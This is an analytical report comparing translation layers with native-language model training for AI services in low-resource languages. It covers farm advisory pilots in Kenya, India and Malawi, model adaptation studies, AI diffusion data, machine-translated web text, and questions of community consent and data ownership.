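Between late 2023 and early 2025, five partnerships, including the one behind Farmer.Chat, built farm advice services for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The services were offered in English, Swahili and Hindi through phone lines, WhatsApp and apps. Most translated farmers' questions into English for an English model, then translated its answers back. One partnership, led by the phone service company Viamo, also built a search tool that could use Swahili farming documents directly.

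*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* gives an unusually frank account of failures in these services. A Hindi speaker may pronounce "mushroom" as *mushraum*. The speech recogniser wrote this as *machchharon*, the translator turned that into "mosquitoes", and the service searched for the wrong thing. Two of the best available translators, from Google and the Indian government's Bhashini programme, translated some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy as "money". Hindi is one of the better-served languages in this field. For Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar, the developers often couldn't get the chain to work well enough to offer a service.

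None of the services could consistently answer a spoken question in under five seconds. One service for farmers cut its average delay by a factor of 25, from about four minutes to just under 10 seconds, partly by running programs inside the country and sending smaller audio files.

60 Decibels also surveyed more than 800 farmers who used these services. It asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the service, and subtracted the share answering 6 or below from the share answering 9 or 10. The result was 60, compared with 26 for other digital farming services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. But 33% said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so. Half of those who had not followed the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies, which better translation can't fix.

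The survey probably makes the services look better than their intended users would find them. Gates Foundation, GIZ and CLEAR Global's *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (2025) describes the aim as reaching people with little literacy or digital skill, but 30% of the farmers surveyed had a university, polytechnic or other higher education.

### Ulangizi and smaller services

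In Malawi, the charity Opportunity International runs Ulangizi, an advice service that farmers use through WhatsApp by text, voice or photograph. According to Microsoft, whose cloud software it runs on, Ulangizi has a full translation layer, draws its answers from Ministry of Agriculture material and replies in Chichewa or Nyanja.

The pilot ran from February to April 2024 with more than 150 of the charity's support agents and government staff, according to TechAcute's *Ulangizi*. Opportunity International's own account, *Farmers Get Agricultural Information Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, says the service "seems to have a positive impact", based on automatic analysis of the conversations, user feedback, and before-and-after surveys of the agents. Without a comparison group, such surveys can't separate the effect of the service from that of the season or other help the farmers received.

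The agents pass on advice to farmers who have no phone or can't read, and agents who know both languages may catch a bad translation. Results from a pilot with agents therefore may not apply to farmers who use Ulangizi without one. But D+C, a development magazine, reports that only about 13% of Malawian farmers regularly get advice from trained officers. Most of the others may have no expert advice without Ulangizi, so a service with some errors could still leave them better off.

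*Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp adviser for farmers who speak Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi and other languages. The adviser translates in both directions and combines farmers' questions with readings from sensors in the field. It also sends unprompted warnings when a reading looks abnormal. A mistranslated warning may be harder to spot than a mistranslated answer, because the farmer has no question to compare it with.

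Pawa AI's Pawa Voice Agents probably doesn't use a translation layer. Russo (2026), in *AI gets chatty in Swahili*, reports that the company develops its own language models for African languages and that the service speaks more than 17 languages, including Swahili, Kikuyu, Luo, Meru and Kamba. Businesses can use it to answer calls, book medical appointments or give farmers prices and weather. The November article covers features and prices but gives no test results, so it can't show whether Pawa's Kikuyu is better than a translation layer's.

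### Randomised trials

No randomised trial has yet shown that any of these services improves harvests or incomes. Such a trial gives a service to people chosen by lottery and compares them with the rest, so any later difference most likely comes from the service.

The first results should come from Farmer.Chat. The AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* lists a trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, due to run from September 2025 to March 2027. Over two growing seasons, the researchers will measure farmers' knowledge, use of recommended practices, yields and household income. Assigning whole villages makes sense, because farmers in the earlier survey often passed the advice to their neighbours.

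An older kind of digital advice service gives some reason for optimism. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* reports an experiment in which access to such a service improved Indian rice farmers' knowledge, raised their yields modestly and greatly reduced their chance of losing the crop. In areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, harvests rose by up to 9%. The service was not an AI translation layer, so the result shows that good advice by phone can help farmers, but not whether a translation layer can deliver that advice.

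The Nakuru trial will compare farmers who have access to Farmer.Chat with farmers who don't. If harvests rise, the trial won't show how much the translation, the farming documents or the model contributed, or whether direct inference would have done better. Kenyan farmers can use English or Swahili, which the strongest models already handle well, so a good result there would be little evidence that the service would work in Fongbe or Wolof.

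An operator can find out much more cheaply whether the translation layer works better than direct inference. It can assign each new user at random to one of the two, then compare how many return, how many report following the advice, and what graders find in a sample of each group's answers. It should do this only after both methods have passed the harm test, since half the users will get whichever one turns out worse.

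## Training a model in the language instead

Developers can train a model, or train an existing one further, on text in a low-resource language so that it can answer without a translation layer. Such a native-language model avoids translation errors in both directions, but it has to learn the language as well as enough facts and reasoning to be useful. With a translation layer, a strong English model already supplies the facts and reasoning.

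### What each route needs

Most developers start from an open model such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen and train it further on text in the new language. This continued pretraining works like the original pretraining, with the model learning to predict the next token. Developers then usually add instruction tuning, which trains the model on thousands of requests paired with good answers so that it responds to questions instead of continuing them. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses old skills, such as English or following a required format, while it learns the new language.

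The choice between further training and a translation layer depends first on how much text exists in the language. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project, sorts languages by their word count in FineWeb2, a public collection of web text. For languages with up to 5 million words, it considers further training infeasible and recommends a translation layer. For languages with between 5 million and 2 billion words, it recommends further training. It describes these boundaries as indicative.

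The computing needed to adapt an existing model to new languages can be inexpensive. In *Qomhrá*, McInerney, Tran and colleagues (2026) added Irish to an 8-billion-parameter model in 44 hours on two Nvidia H100 chips. In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) adapted a model of the same size to 16 African languages in 355 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, those runs would cost about $265 and $1,065, not counting trial runs or salaries.

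Data can cost far more. TRT Balkan's *AI is finally trying to speak African languages* describes a $2.2 million project that recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages, or about $122,000 per language. Training a model also takes engineers who can run a large training job and speakers who can write and check the data. For Irish, McInerney and colleagues relied on one native speaker and one second-language speaker.

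A regional model spreads these costs over a group of languages, often 10 to 20. Training a small model from scratch avoids relying on someone else's model, but there is rarely enough text. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, mostly English. When Buzaaba and colleagues tested InkubaLM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model built for African languages, it averaged 24.8% on a four-option exam where random guessing would average 25%.

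Waiting for frontier models to improve costs speakers nothing up front, but leaves the timing to the companies.

### Five methods on the same tasks

Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, compared a translation layer with several kinds of training. They tested three small English-centric models (Llama 2 7B, MPT-7B and Phi-2) in five languages (Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Burmese and Thai) on seven kinds of task. NLLB-200 translated in both directions. The table shows Llama 2's results in Hausa. The summary score measures word overlap with a reference, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

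| Method | Summaries | Maths | Exam questions | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inference | 15.4 | 2.3 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| Translation layer | 4.3 | 4.0 | 22.5 | 35.1 |
| Continued pretraining | 7.8 | 1.2 | 15.7 | 32.9 |
| New Hausa token list, then continued pretraining | 1.9 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 18.4 |
| Instruction tuning on translated examples | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 | not run |
| Guessing | | about 0 | 25 | 33.3 |

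The two methods without training nearly always won. Translation beat direct inference in eight of nine mathematics comparisons across the three African languages. Direct inference won all three comparisons on Hausa summaries and all nine on finding names in a text. Names have to match the original exactly, a requirement that also favoured untranslated text in Mondshine and colleagues' tests.

Direct inference could not run on most tasks in Burmese and Thai. A question and one worked example did not fit into the prompt, probably because these scripts take so many tokens.

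Toukmaji and Flanigan attribute the poor results of training to catastrophic forgetting, which they measure by how often a reply has the required form, such as a letter from A to D. On the exam questions, 97% of replies had the required form with direct inference, compared with 23% after continued pretraining and 4% after instruction tuning.

These results are weak evidence against training in general. The models were trained on at most 25 million tokens of the new language, compared with the 10 billion that Buzaaba and colleagues used. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, was six times the value that *AfriqueLLM* later found best for keeping old skills while adding African languages. The scores are also so low that no method was usable, and most of the exam scores are below what guessing would earn. Two of Phi-2's Kinyarwanda translation scores match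 its Hausa scores to four decimal places, which may be a copying mistake. The study does show that a small training run can leave a model worse than it was.

### Lugha-Llama

Buzaaba and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on much more text. They trained one version on 10 billion tokens from a cleaned collection of 16 African languages plus English, French, Arabic and Portuguese. For a second version, they replaced 4 billion of those tokens with educational web pages in English, and for a third they used English mathematics pages instead.

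The educational version did best on exam questions. Its average score across the 11 tested languages in its training data rose from 30.6% to 36.6%. The mathematics version did best on factual questions, scoring 37.7 compared with 20.1 for the original Llama. Both were trained on 40% less of the main collection than the first version, so a model can evidently learn things from some English text and use them in Hausa or Igbo.

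To test whether the English language or the content of the educational pages helped, Buzaaba and colleagues had GPT-4o translate some of the pages into Swahili. They trained new versions on 1 billion tokens each. The Swahili exam score was 41.0% with ordinary Swahili text alone, 42.6% with a mix containing 40% English educational pages, and 46.0% with a mix containing 40% translated pages. The content seems to matter more than the language, but the exam had 500 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 4 points.

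Lugha-Llama still does badly at most of what an advice service needs. The educational version scores 66.6% on the English version of the exam, 30 points higher than in the African languages, so a translation layer could do better even if the translator made many mistakes. Its mathematics scores stay between 5% and 6%, but the original Llama scored only 16% on that test in English, so the test set-up probably hid much of the models' ability. Scores barely improved in Luganda, Wolof, Twi, Ewe and Lingala, which were not in the training data. Lugha-Llama is also too large for most home computers, and an operator would have to add instruction tuning.

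*AfriqueLLM* later showed that better data and a better starting model help a good deal. It trained six open models further on about 25 billion tokens in 20 African languages and four major ones. With ordinary text alone, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got slightly worse at mathematics and exam questions. Adding computer code, mathematics pages and documents that GPT-4.1 had translated from English raised its mathematics score from 24.1% to 30.9%. The best model was built from Qwen 3 14B, and its average score over seven tasks rose from 40.3 to 63.6, ahead of the larger Gemma 3 27B at 60.7.

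### Qomhrá

Irish has much more text than most low-resource languages. McInerney and colleagues gathered about 2.4 billion characters of Irish text, added 0.8 billion of English, and trained Qwen3-8B further on the mixture. For instruction tuning, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate about 15,000 English examples into Irish, for a total of about 30,000 in the two languages.

The Qomhrá paper reports gains of up to 29% in Irish over UCCIX, the earlier open Irish model. The figure is a difference in percentage points on a quiz about Ireland, where Qomhrá scored 68.1% and UCCIX 38.9%. UCCIX is a weak baseline, because Llama 3.1 scored 48.6% with no extra Irish training. The fairer measure is the gain of about 22 points over Qomhrá's base model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 46.3%.

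Qomhrá also kept its English ability, scoring 80.3% on the English version of the quiz, the same as before training, while UCCIX scored 37.0%. McInerney and colleagues credit the larger share of English in Qomhrá's training text, 25% compared with 1% for UCCIX.

Qomhrá still scores 12 points lower in Irish than in English, which gives a rough target for a translation layer. A translator in front of the same model would beat direct inference in Irish on this quiz if translating the questions into English lowered its score by fewer than 12 points. Before the extra training, the layer could have lost 34 points and still matched direct inference.

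Qomhrá translates poorly. After McInerney and colleagues removed the extra text it kept adding, it scored about 22 BLEU in each direction on health texts, while UCCIX scored 33 into Irish and 46 into English. Instruction tuning then cut Qomhrá's scores to 8 and 12. McInerney and colleagues conclude that machine-translated examples taught the model to answer questions but damaged its Irish. The speakers in the study judged commercial models and training examples, not Qomhrá, which was tested automatically. Those tests can't show whether Irish speakers would find its answers natural.

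### One language or many

Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper that Koyejo co-wrote, describes three kinds of model. Large American companies mostly build models covering 100 or more languages. Universities, governments and nonprofits in the Global South build regional models for 10 to 20 languages. Public and private groups also build models for a single language, which they can tailor to it. A model covering more languages reaches more people for one investment, but its developers give each language less attention. Zamir and colleagues cite research in which overall performance falls as developers add languages.

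*AfriqueLLM* expanded a 4-billion-parameter model from 20 African languages to 50 without lowering its average score on the original 20, which stayed at 58.3. On five of the new languages, including Luganda and Wolof, the average rose from 32.0 to 48.6. Those five had gained nothing from training on the original 20, so a regional model helps only the languages whose text is in its training data. Adaptation can also lower scores in major languages. The adapted Llama's average English score fell by 11%, while the adapted Qwen 3 8B's barely changed.

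### Chichewa, and how the routes combine

Chichewa, also called Nyanja, is the main language of Malawi, where fewer than 4% of people speak English. It is the language of Ulangizi, the farming service that uses a translation layer. Zamir and colleagues adapted Gemma 3 to Chichewa by training it on 433 million tokens, a third of them real Chichewa text, a third English text, and a third English text translated into Chichewa.

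Translation thus supplied training data for a model that people can use without translation, though its contribution was modest. In tests of the 4-billion-parameter version, the average score was 40.0 for the original Gemma, 48.8 after training on Chichewa web text alone, and 51.8 after training on the full mixture. The translated pages accounted for about 2 points of that last 3-point gain, and cleaning the web text and adding English accounted for nearly 1.

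Translated data also complicates testing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a 2026 study of Greek, found that an untuned model scored 95.6% on human-translated mathematics problems and 90.7% on machine-translated ones. Models tuned on data from the commercial model family that produced the machine translations did slightly better on the machine-translated set, because they had learned its style. Zamir and colleagues used machine translation for ten of their Chichewa tests, so their reported average gain of about 12% may be too high. But their 12-billion-parameter model also improved on professionally translated exam questions, scoring 66.2% compared with 55.0% for the original Gemma.

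The World Bank is collecting more Chichewa data in a pilot funded by the Gates Foundation. According to Nation Online's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project* (2026), the team has about 7,000 hours of radio recordings. At 100 words a minute, that is about 42 million words, or roughly 100 million tokens. *AfriqueLLM* found 230 million tokens of Chichewa text on the web, so the recordings could add about 40% more if they contain little music and the team can transcribe them accurately.

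*Innovative Discussion on AI and Language Access in Malawi* (2025), an announcement from the Malawian university MUBAS, describes a planned digital library to be built with publishers, media houses and the national statistics office. The organisers list intellectual property and long-term national management among the problems to solve. ITWeb's *Malawi develops Chichewa AI models* adds that the project is seeking licensed content and plans voice and text chatbots for small farmers, as well as health and financial uses. Neither account reports a test of a finished model.

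The same recordings and texts could improve a translation layer. Transcribed speech trains a speech recogniser, and plain Chichewa text can train a translator through back-translation, as in Meta's Omnilingual MT. Translated sentence pairs are less reliable as general training data. In *AfriqueLLM*, they slightly improved the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 but made the 12-billion-parameter one worse.

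A native-language model can also serve as the translator. The adapted 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 66.2 on translation involving African languages, compared with 62.4 for the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 and 65.7 for the 54-billion-parameter version. An operator could therefore have a stronger English model answer and use the native-language model to translate the answer into the user's language.

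### Waiting for frontier models

Frontier models' rapid progress in Yoruba and Swahili is a reason to wait for them to improve, but progress has not been steady in every language. In June, Údarás na Gaeltachta (2026), the Irish agency for Irish-speaking regions, published a ranking of models on Irish-language tasks. Google's Gemini Flash came first, ahead of larger models, and Claude 3.7 appeared to do worse than Claude 3.5 on many tasks. Speakers who wait still need their own tests to know when a model is good enough.

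The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. They want 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to be able to use AI in their own language and voice. They plan to share data under open licences and use benchmarks to track progress, but will spend the coming year working out the coalition's structure and governance. The announcement does not commit any specific company to a specific language.

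### Which route to choose

For a language with almost no digital text, a translation layer is the only practical choice, and even that needs a usable translator. Zamir and colleagues built one for Inuktitut, a language of Arctic Canada, and translating questions gave about 14% higher accuracy than asking the model directly in Inuktitut. With fewer than 100 translated sentences, putting examples into a chatbot's prompt can work better than fine-tuning a translator, according to earlier research reviewed in *A Komi-Yazva--Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (2026). Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* (2026) argues that many languages lack the digital foundations needed to build training data.

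Further training becomes worthwhile at around 100 million tokens of real text, roughly what the Chichewa and Tswana models had. It suits services that must write well in the language, summarise local documents or run without an internet connection. If the same funder serves several languages, a regional model is usually better value, provided its training data includes text in each language. An operator should compare the trained model with the translation layer on the same questions before replacing the layer. Neither *AfriqueLLM* nor the work on Chichewa made this comparison.

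Training a model from scratch makes sense only for a narrow job, such as sorting messages on a cheap phone, and InkubaLM's scores suggest that even such a model needs careful testing.

Where a frontier model already answers nearly as well in the language as in English, an operator can use it directly and spend the money on testing and local documents. Further training in such a language is unlikely to add much. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found that further training Llama 3.1 8B on German and Thai, which it already translated well, did not consistently improve its translation.

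Cost used to be a stronger reason to choose a translation layer. The Gates Foundation's *Unleashing the Benefits of Large Language Models (LLMs) to Low-Resource Languages* describes a Rwandan health project that planned to connect a translation model to GPT-4 because training a Kinyarwanda model was too expensive. *AfriqueLLM* has since released free models that cover Kinyarwanda, and the best of them raised the average Kinyarwanda score from 31.0 to 61.0. A similar project today could start from that model and pay mainly for instruction tuning and medical testing, or keep the translation layer and use the model as its translator.

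## Does the layer reduce or entrench the disadvantage?

A translation layer that gives a farmer a good answer in Luganda helps that farmer. Whether it also helps Luganda speakers as a group depends on what their disadvantage is, and people who write about that disadvantage mean at least four different things by it.

### What would count as progress

The simplest measure of the disadvantage is the share of speakers who use AI at all. A stricter one is whether a Luganda speaker gets answers as good as an English speaker does. Some people care more about how much schools, clinics, courts and websites use the language. Others care about whether speakers decide who may collect data in their language, how software uses it and who profits.

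The same choice can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A free chatbot from a foreign company can bring in many new users but give speakers no say in how it works. A community that refuses to hand over its recordings keeps control but may wait years for a usable service.

The gap between users of the layer and English speakers can widen even as the service improves. In the invented example used earlier, a perfect English model would raise the share of right answers from 65% to 76% for users of the layer and from 85% to 100% for English speakers, so the gap would grow from 20 points to 24. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) compares low-resource languages to Achilles chasing the tortoise, which has always moved on by the time he reaches the place where it was.

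### How far language lowers AI use

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) uses anonymous data on the use of Microsoft products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. In the first half of 2025, the share was 22.9% in the Global North and 13.1% in the Global South. By the second quarter of 2026, it had reached 28.8% and 16.2%, according to IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news story on Microsoft's next release. Microsoft calls this a widening gap. The difference grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio between the two shares barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.78.

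Poorer countries differ from richer ones in much more than language. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of language by comparing countries whose dominant national language has little text on the web with all other countries. AI use in 2025 was 9.9% in the first group and 21.3% in the second, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. The gap shrank to 2.1 points when the paper gave more weight to the comparison countries that most resembled the first group in income, electricity, internet access and age structure.

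The paper describes this as a shortfall of about 20%, because 2.1 points is about a fifth of the 10% who use AI in these countries. Measured against the 12.1% who would use it without the language handicap, the shortfall is 17%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points, or 40,000 to 380,000 missing users in a country with 10 million people of working age. Three other statistical methods gave estimates between 1.7 and 2.3 points, and the intervals for two of them just include zero. After weighting, the comparison group carries only as much information as about 21 countries.

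The country labels are also crude. Benin, Senegal and Mali count as high-resource, presumably because of French, although many people there speak Fon, Wolof or Bambara. Indonesia counts as low-resource, although the paper lists Indonesian among the languages with a moderate amount of text. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of labelling countries gave similar or larger effects, but they did not adjust for schooling or digital skills. Microsoft estimates that 70% of people in the North and 48% in the South have basic digital skills. Some of the 2.1 points may therefore reflect education.

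The estimate is probably an upper limit for a translation layer among people who already use apps and websites, since a layer gives them less than a model that knows their language well. It is a poor guide to people who would phone an advice line, because Microsoft's data probably don't include them.

Microsoft also credits better local-language support for the fast growth of AI use in Asia. Between the first half of 2025 and March 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 43% in South Korea, 34% in Japan and 31% in Laos. The timing fits in Japan, where models' scores on a standard exam rose from 50% in early 2023 to 80% in 2024. But new government policies and new image tools arrived in the same period. The benchmark Microsoft cites covers the main language of only three of the fifteen fastest-growing countries, and it does not cover Lao.

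If Microsoft is right about Japan and South Korea, the growth came from models that handle the languages directly. Good translation software for Japanese existed long before those models, and anyone could have pasted its output into a chatbot. But a built-in layer is much more convenient than copying and pasting, so the comparison is only weak evidence against layers.

### What English-language use hides

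*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) sampled 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. In Asia and Africa, people used English far more than expected from the number of English speakers there, and languages that models handled badly were especially rare.

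Daepp and Slaughter conclude that people rely on English when AI supports their own language poorly, but schoolwork may explain part of the pattern. It was the main use for most people in two-thirds of the countries, and it was more common in poorer ones. Many African schools teach in English or French, so pupils may paste in English questions because their homework is in English.

The sample also leaves out the people a layer is meant for. The study excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, and someone who knows no English will stop using a chatbot that writes nonsense in Wolof. A layer used mostly by people who could have used English is convenient for them but gives few new people access. This is a real risk for the farming services, since many of their surveyed users had some higher education.

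### The case that the layer helps

The layer can serve people now. In Malawi, where few farmers get regular advice from trained officers, a Chichewa speaker who waits for an excellent Chichewa model may wait through several harvests. There also seems to be demand. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found substantial use of AI among people in lower-income countries who are already online.

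English models also improve without any work by the language community, although the example above shows that poor translation limits the benefit. Translators for the best-known low-resource languages improve too, but a small language gets a better translator only when someone pays for data in it.

The best argument for the layer is that it makes good use of scarce money and data, because a translator is useful for much more than chatbots. A council can use it to draft a notice, a nurse can use it with a patient, and a broadcaster can use it for subtitles, provided that a speaker checks anything important. A model trained to answer farming questions in one language has fewer other uses. The sentences that people translate for the layer can also be reused in other projects, if the contract allows it.

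Misra and colleagues write that better training data is "the only solution" and that there is no workaround. Their study did not test any workaround, and the gains from translating Yoruba exam questions seem to contradict the claim. Zamir and Hamidouche, two of the paper's five authors, have since recommended a translation layer for languages with almost no text. The claim is more plausible if it means that a layer also needs data, because someone has to collect enough to build the translator.

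### An interface to English content

Critics object that the layer lets people use their own language only to reach English content. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses. A model trained mostly on English material will tend to reflect it in advice on marriage, debt or disciplining children, whatever language the user reads. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) argues that this makes the beliefs of well-resourced countries look universal.

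Retrieval can put local documents in front of the model, but only where such documents exist. The Coalition on Digital Impact, a group that campaigns for a multilingual internet, surveyed organisations that work with underserved language communities. Only about 29% of them said that those communities can navigate the internet in their own language, as the coalition's director reports in CircleID's *AI Is Raising the Stakes for Language Inclusion on the Internet* (2026). The local-language material that exists is mostly news and social media, while schooling materials and government services are largely available only in dominant languages. The survey asked organisations rather than speakers, and these organisations probably see the worst-served communities.

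A translation layer can make a language's disadvantage easier to ignore. If an office believes that citizens can ask a chatbot in Acholi, it has less reason to publish its forms in Acholi. No study has measured whether offices behave this way. A layer could also have the opposite effect, because a ministry that receives thousands of questions in a language learns that people want to deal with the ministry in that language.

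Keeping conversations in English saves tokens, but if the operator stores only the English, the speakers' original Luganda questions are lost. If the operator keeps the original recordings, with the speakers' consent, the service builds a collection of everyday speech about real problems. Such data is scarce in most low-resource languages, where much of the existing text is religious.

### Who owns the parts

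A community that uses a layer depends on the owners of the translator and the English model. Either owner can suddenly raise prices, withdraw a language or change the software.

The translator is harder to replace than the model. Several companies sell a model that reads and writes English well enough, but many languages may have only one usable translator, as Gemini's lead in the round-trip test suggests. Anyone can keep a copy of NLLB-200 and run it whatever Meta decides later, but that isn't possible with Meta's newer translator.

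Free access can create dependence, as a high price can. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) describes how the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek spread across Africa with the help of a free service, promotion and partnerships with firms such as Huawei. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and presents its rise as part of a race between the United States and China. DeepSeek also publishes its model under an open licence, so an African operator can run its own copy. That operator depends on DeepSeek much less than one that uses the free chatbot, but it needs its own powerful computers.

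A native-language model doesn't remove this dependence, since most developers build on an open model from Meta, Google or Alibaba. But they keep the finished model even if the company stops releasing new ones.

Speakers may also object to a translator that works well. In *Closing the gap*, Okolo and Tano (2024) discuss Google's decision to add Romani to Google Translate. They cite cases in Hungary and Romania in which police misused Romani translations to target young Roma, and argue that companies should get a community's consent. Inbound translation lets a clinic understand its patients, but it also lets outsiders read what speakers write to each other. An operator has little excuse for not asking a body that represents all of a language's speakers where one exists, but consent is hard to organise for a language with millions of speakers and no such body.

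Some communities have tried to keep ownership of the data. Koyejo says in Stanford's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind* that some are writing licences that let developers train on the material while contributors keep their rights. Okolo and Tano describe a collection of African American English that Google paid for and built with Howard University, which owns and manages it. They also warn that fully open licences let companies profit from data without paying the people who supplied it. Restrictive licences have a drawback too, because small local developers often depend on open data.

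### Whether the money moves elsewhere

A layer could harm a language by convincing funders that the problem is solved. Okolo and Tano write, without giving figures, that investors have put less into small organisations serving particular communities because they wrongly believe the big companies' translators have made these organisations redundant. The Brookings Institution, which published the article, receives money from Google and Meta, so the argument at least runs against its donors' interests.

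However, native-language work has continued while translators improved, as the adapted Chichewa, Irish and African regional models show. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Togo was asking its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for models that suit the country's languages. One supporter described this as a way for developing countries to assert their "cultural sovereignty".

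These projects favour languages with millions of speakers or a government behind them. A smaller language could easily get a translator and then nothing more. Translators and these projects use mostly the same materials, so a funder can guard against this by paying for recordings and original texts in the same grant as the translator. The community would then still have the recordings and texts if the layer later fails or becomes unnecessary.

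### Machine text on the web

The best-supported fear is that bad translations will fill the web in a small language and then become training data. Wikipedia matters here because it is often one of the largest collections of text in a small language. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's own audit of the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, found machine-translated text in more than two-thirds of the longer pages.

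In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) grouped 6.4 billion sentences from across the web, in 90 languages, with their translations. A sentence that appears in eight or more languages is unlikely to have been translated by a person each time, so large groups suggest machine translation. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most data appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least.

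They also had a program estimate the quality of the translations. Pairs from groups of two scored 74.5 on average, and pairs from groups of eight or more scored 68.3. The English sentences in the large groups were shorter, and 40% of them were opinion or chat, compared with 23% in groups of two. The researchers looked up a hundred of these sentences and found that most came from low-effort articles, such as one with six tips for new boat owners. They suspect that website owners write such articles in English and translate them into many languages to earn money from advertising.

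The paper supports its conclusion about small languages only indirectly. Thompson and colleagues measured translation quality only between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. They could not work out what share of web text had a translation for the 36 least-resourced of the 90 languages. Humans translate some texts, above all the Bible, into many languages, although religious text made up only about 5% of the English sentences in the largest groups. The web pages date from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots made translation much easier.

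Thompson and colleagues also note that their findings shouldn't apply to languages that no translator supports. Without a system that can write Siwu, for example, nobody can flood the web with machine-translated Siwu. Building the first translator for a language therefore provides a service but also creates the risk that machine-translated text will flood the web in that language.

How much text a layer adds to the web depends on whether its operator publishes the answers or only sends them privately, for example to a farmer's phone. Even a small published archive can matter. At 100 words an answer, 50,000 published answers would come to 5 million words, the amount of web text below which *BYOL* describes further training as infeasible.

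Some researchers think machine-translated training data is less harmful than it sounds. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) cites experiments in Arabic and Indian languages in which models trained on translated text did as well on later tasks as models trained on native text, but notes that nobody yet knows whether this holds for larger models. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) translated carefully chosen English pages into nine languages, including Swahili and Welsh, on the theory that the useful patterns in good text survive an imperfect translation.

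These results are reassuring about deliberately translated training text, but much less so about translations collected from the web. The researchers chose good English pages and knew which text was translated, so they could adjust its share of the training data. Developers who collect web text get advertising pages produced by old and new translation systems, with no labels to identify them. Tests on later tasks may also miss damage to a model's command of the language. In the Irish experiment, the model learned to answer questions from translated examples, but its Irish got worse.

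Translators are vulnerable too. Back-translation works only if the text in the low-resource language is genuine. If an older translator produced it, the new one will learn its mistakes.

Operators can limit the harm cheaply by keeping unreviewed translations off public pages, labeling the translations they do publish, and having speakers correct anything that goes to Wikipedia. Thompson and colleagues suggest that developers can also filter out sentences that appear in many languages at once, although in a small language this could remove some genuine translations.

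### Local languages and shared languages

Steven Bird, a linguist who works with a Kunwinjku-speaking community in northern Australia, questions whether many communities need a translator. In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022), he argues that engineers are wrong to rank all languages on one scale by how much data they have. He distinguishes standardised languages, which have a settled spelling, schools and mass media, from local languages, which are small and mostly spoken. Contact languages, such as Aboriginal English, connect people from different language areas.

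Many people use several languages for different purposes. They may use a contact language for trade and government, and a local one for family, land and passing on knowledge. Bird concludes that speech tools for contact languages and regional accents would bring many people into the information society, and that bilingual people can do the rest. He quotes Roland Kuhn, who works on Indigenous languages in Canada, as saying that apart from the Inuit, no Indigenous community his team had spoken with showed much interest in machine translation. The communities more often wanted help learning and using their ancestral language.

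Bird's main example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Australian government told Yolŋu people in the north to wash their hands and stand apart from each other. Many lived in overcrowded houses, where telling people to stay in their family groups would have made more sense. Elders objected that officials had bypassed them and picked one person to carry the news. Bird writes that "this is not a translation problem", since a perfect translation would have delivered the same unsuitable instruction. Another approach worked better. Educators and Yolŋu participants discussed how to explain each idea in Yolŋu languages as it came up, which exposed misunderstandings in time to correct them.

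Unlike a broadcast, a chatbot lets the user ask the question and ask again, which answers part of the objection. But the English model's answers still can't reflect that the house is full unless someone says so, and they can't draw on the knowledge of elders whom nobody consulted.

Bird's argument also applies to fewer languages than it first seems to. He accepts that building technology makes sense for languages such as Irish and Zulu, whose communities want it. Hausa, with 58 million speakers, and Chichewa, the shared language for much of Malawi, don't fit his description of a small local language. His direct experience and Kuhn's come from Australia and Canada, where most Indigenous people also speak English or, in Canada, French, whereas few Malawians speak English.

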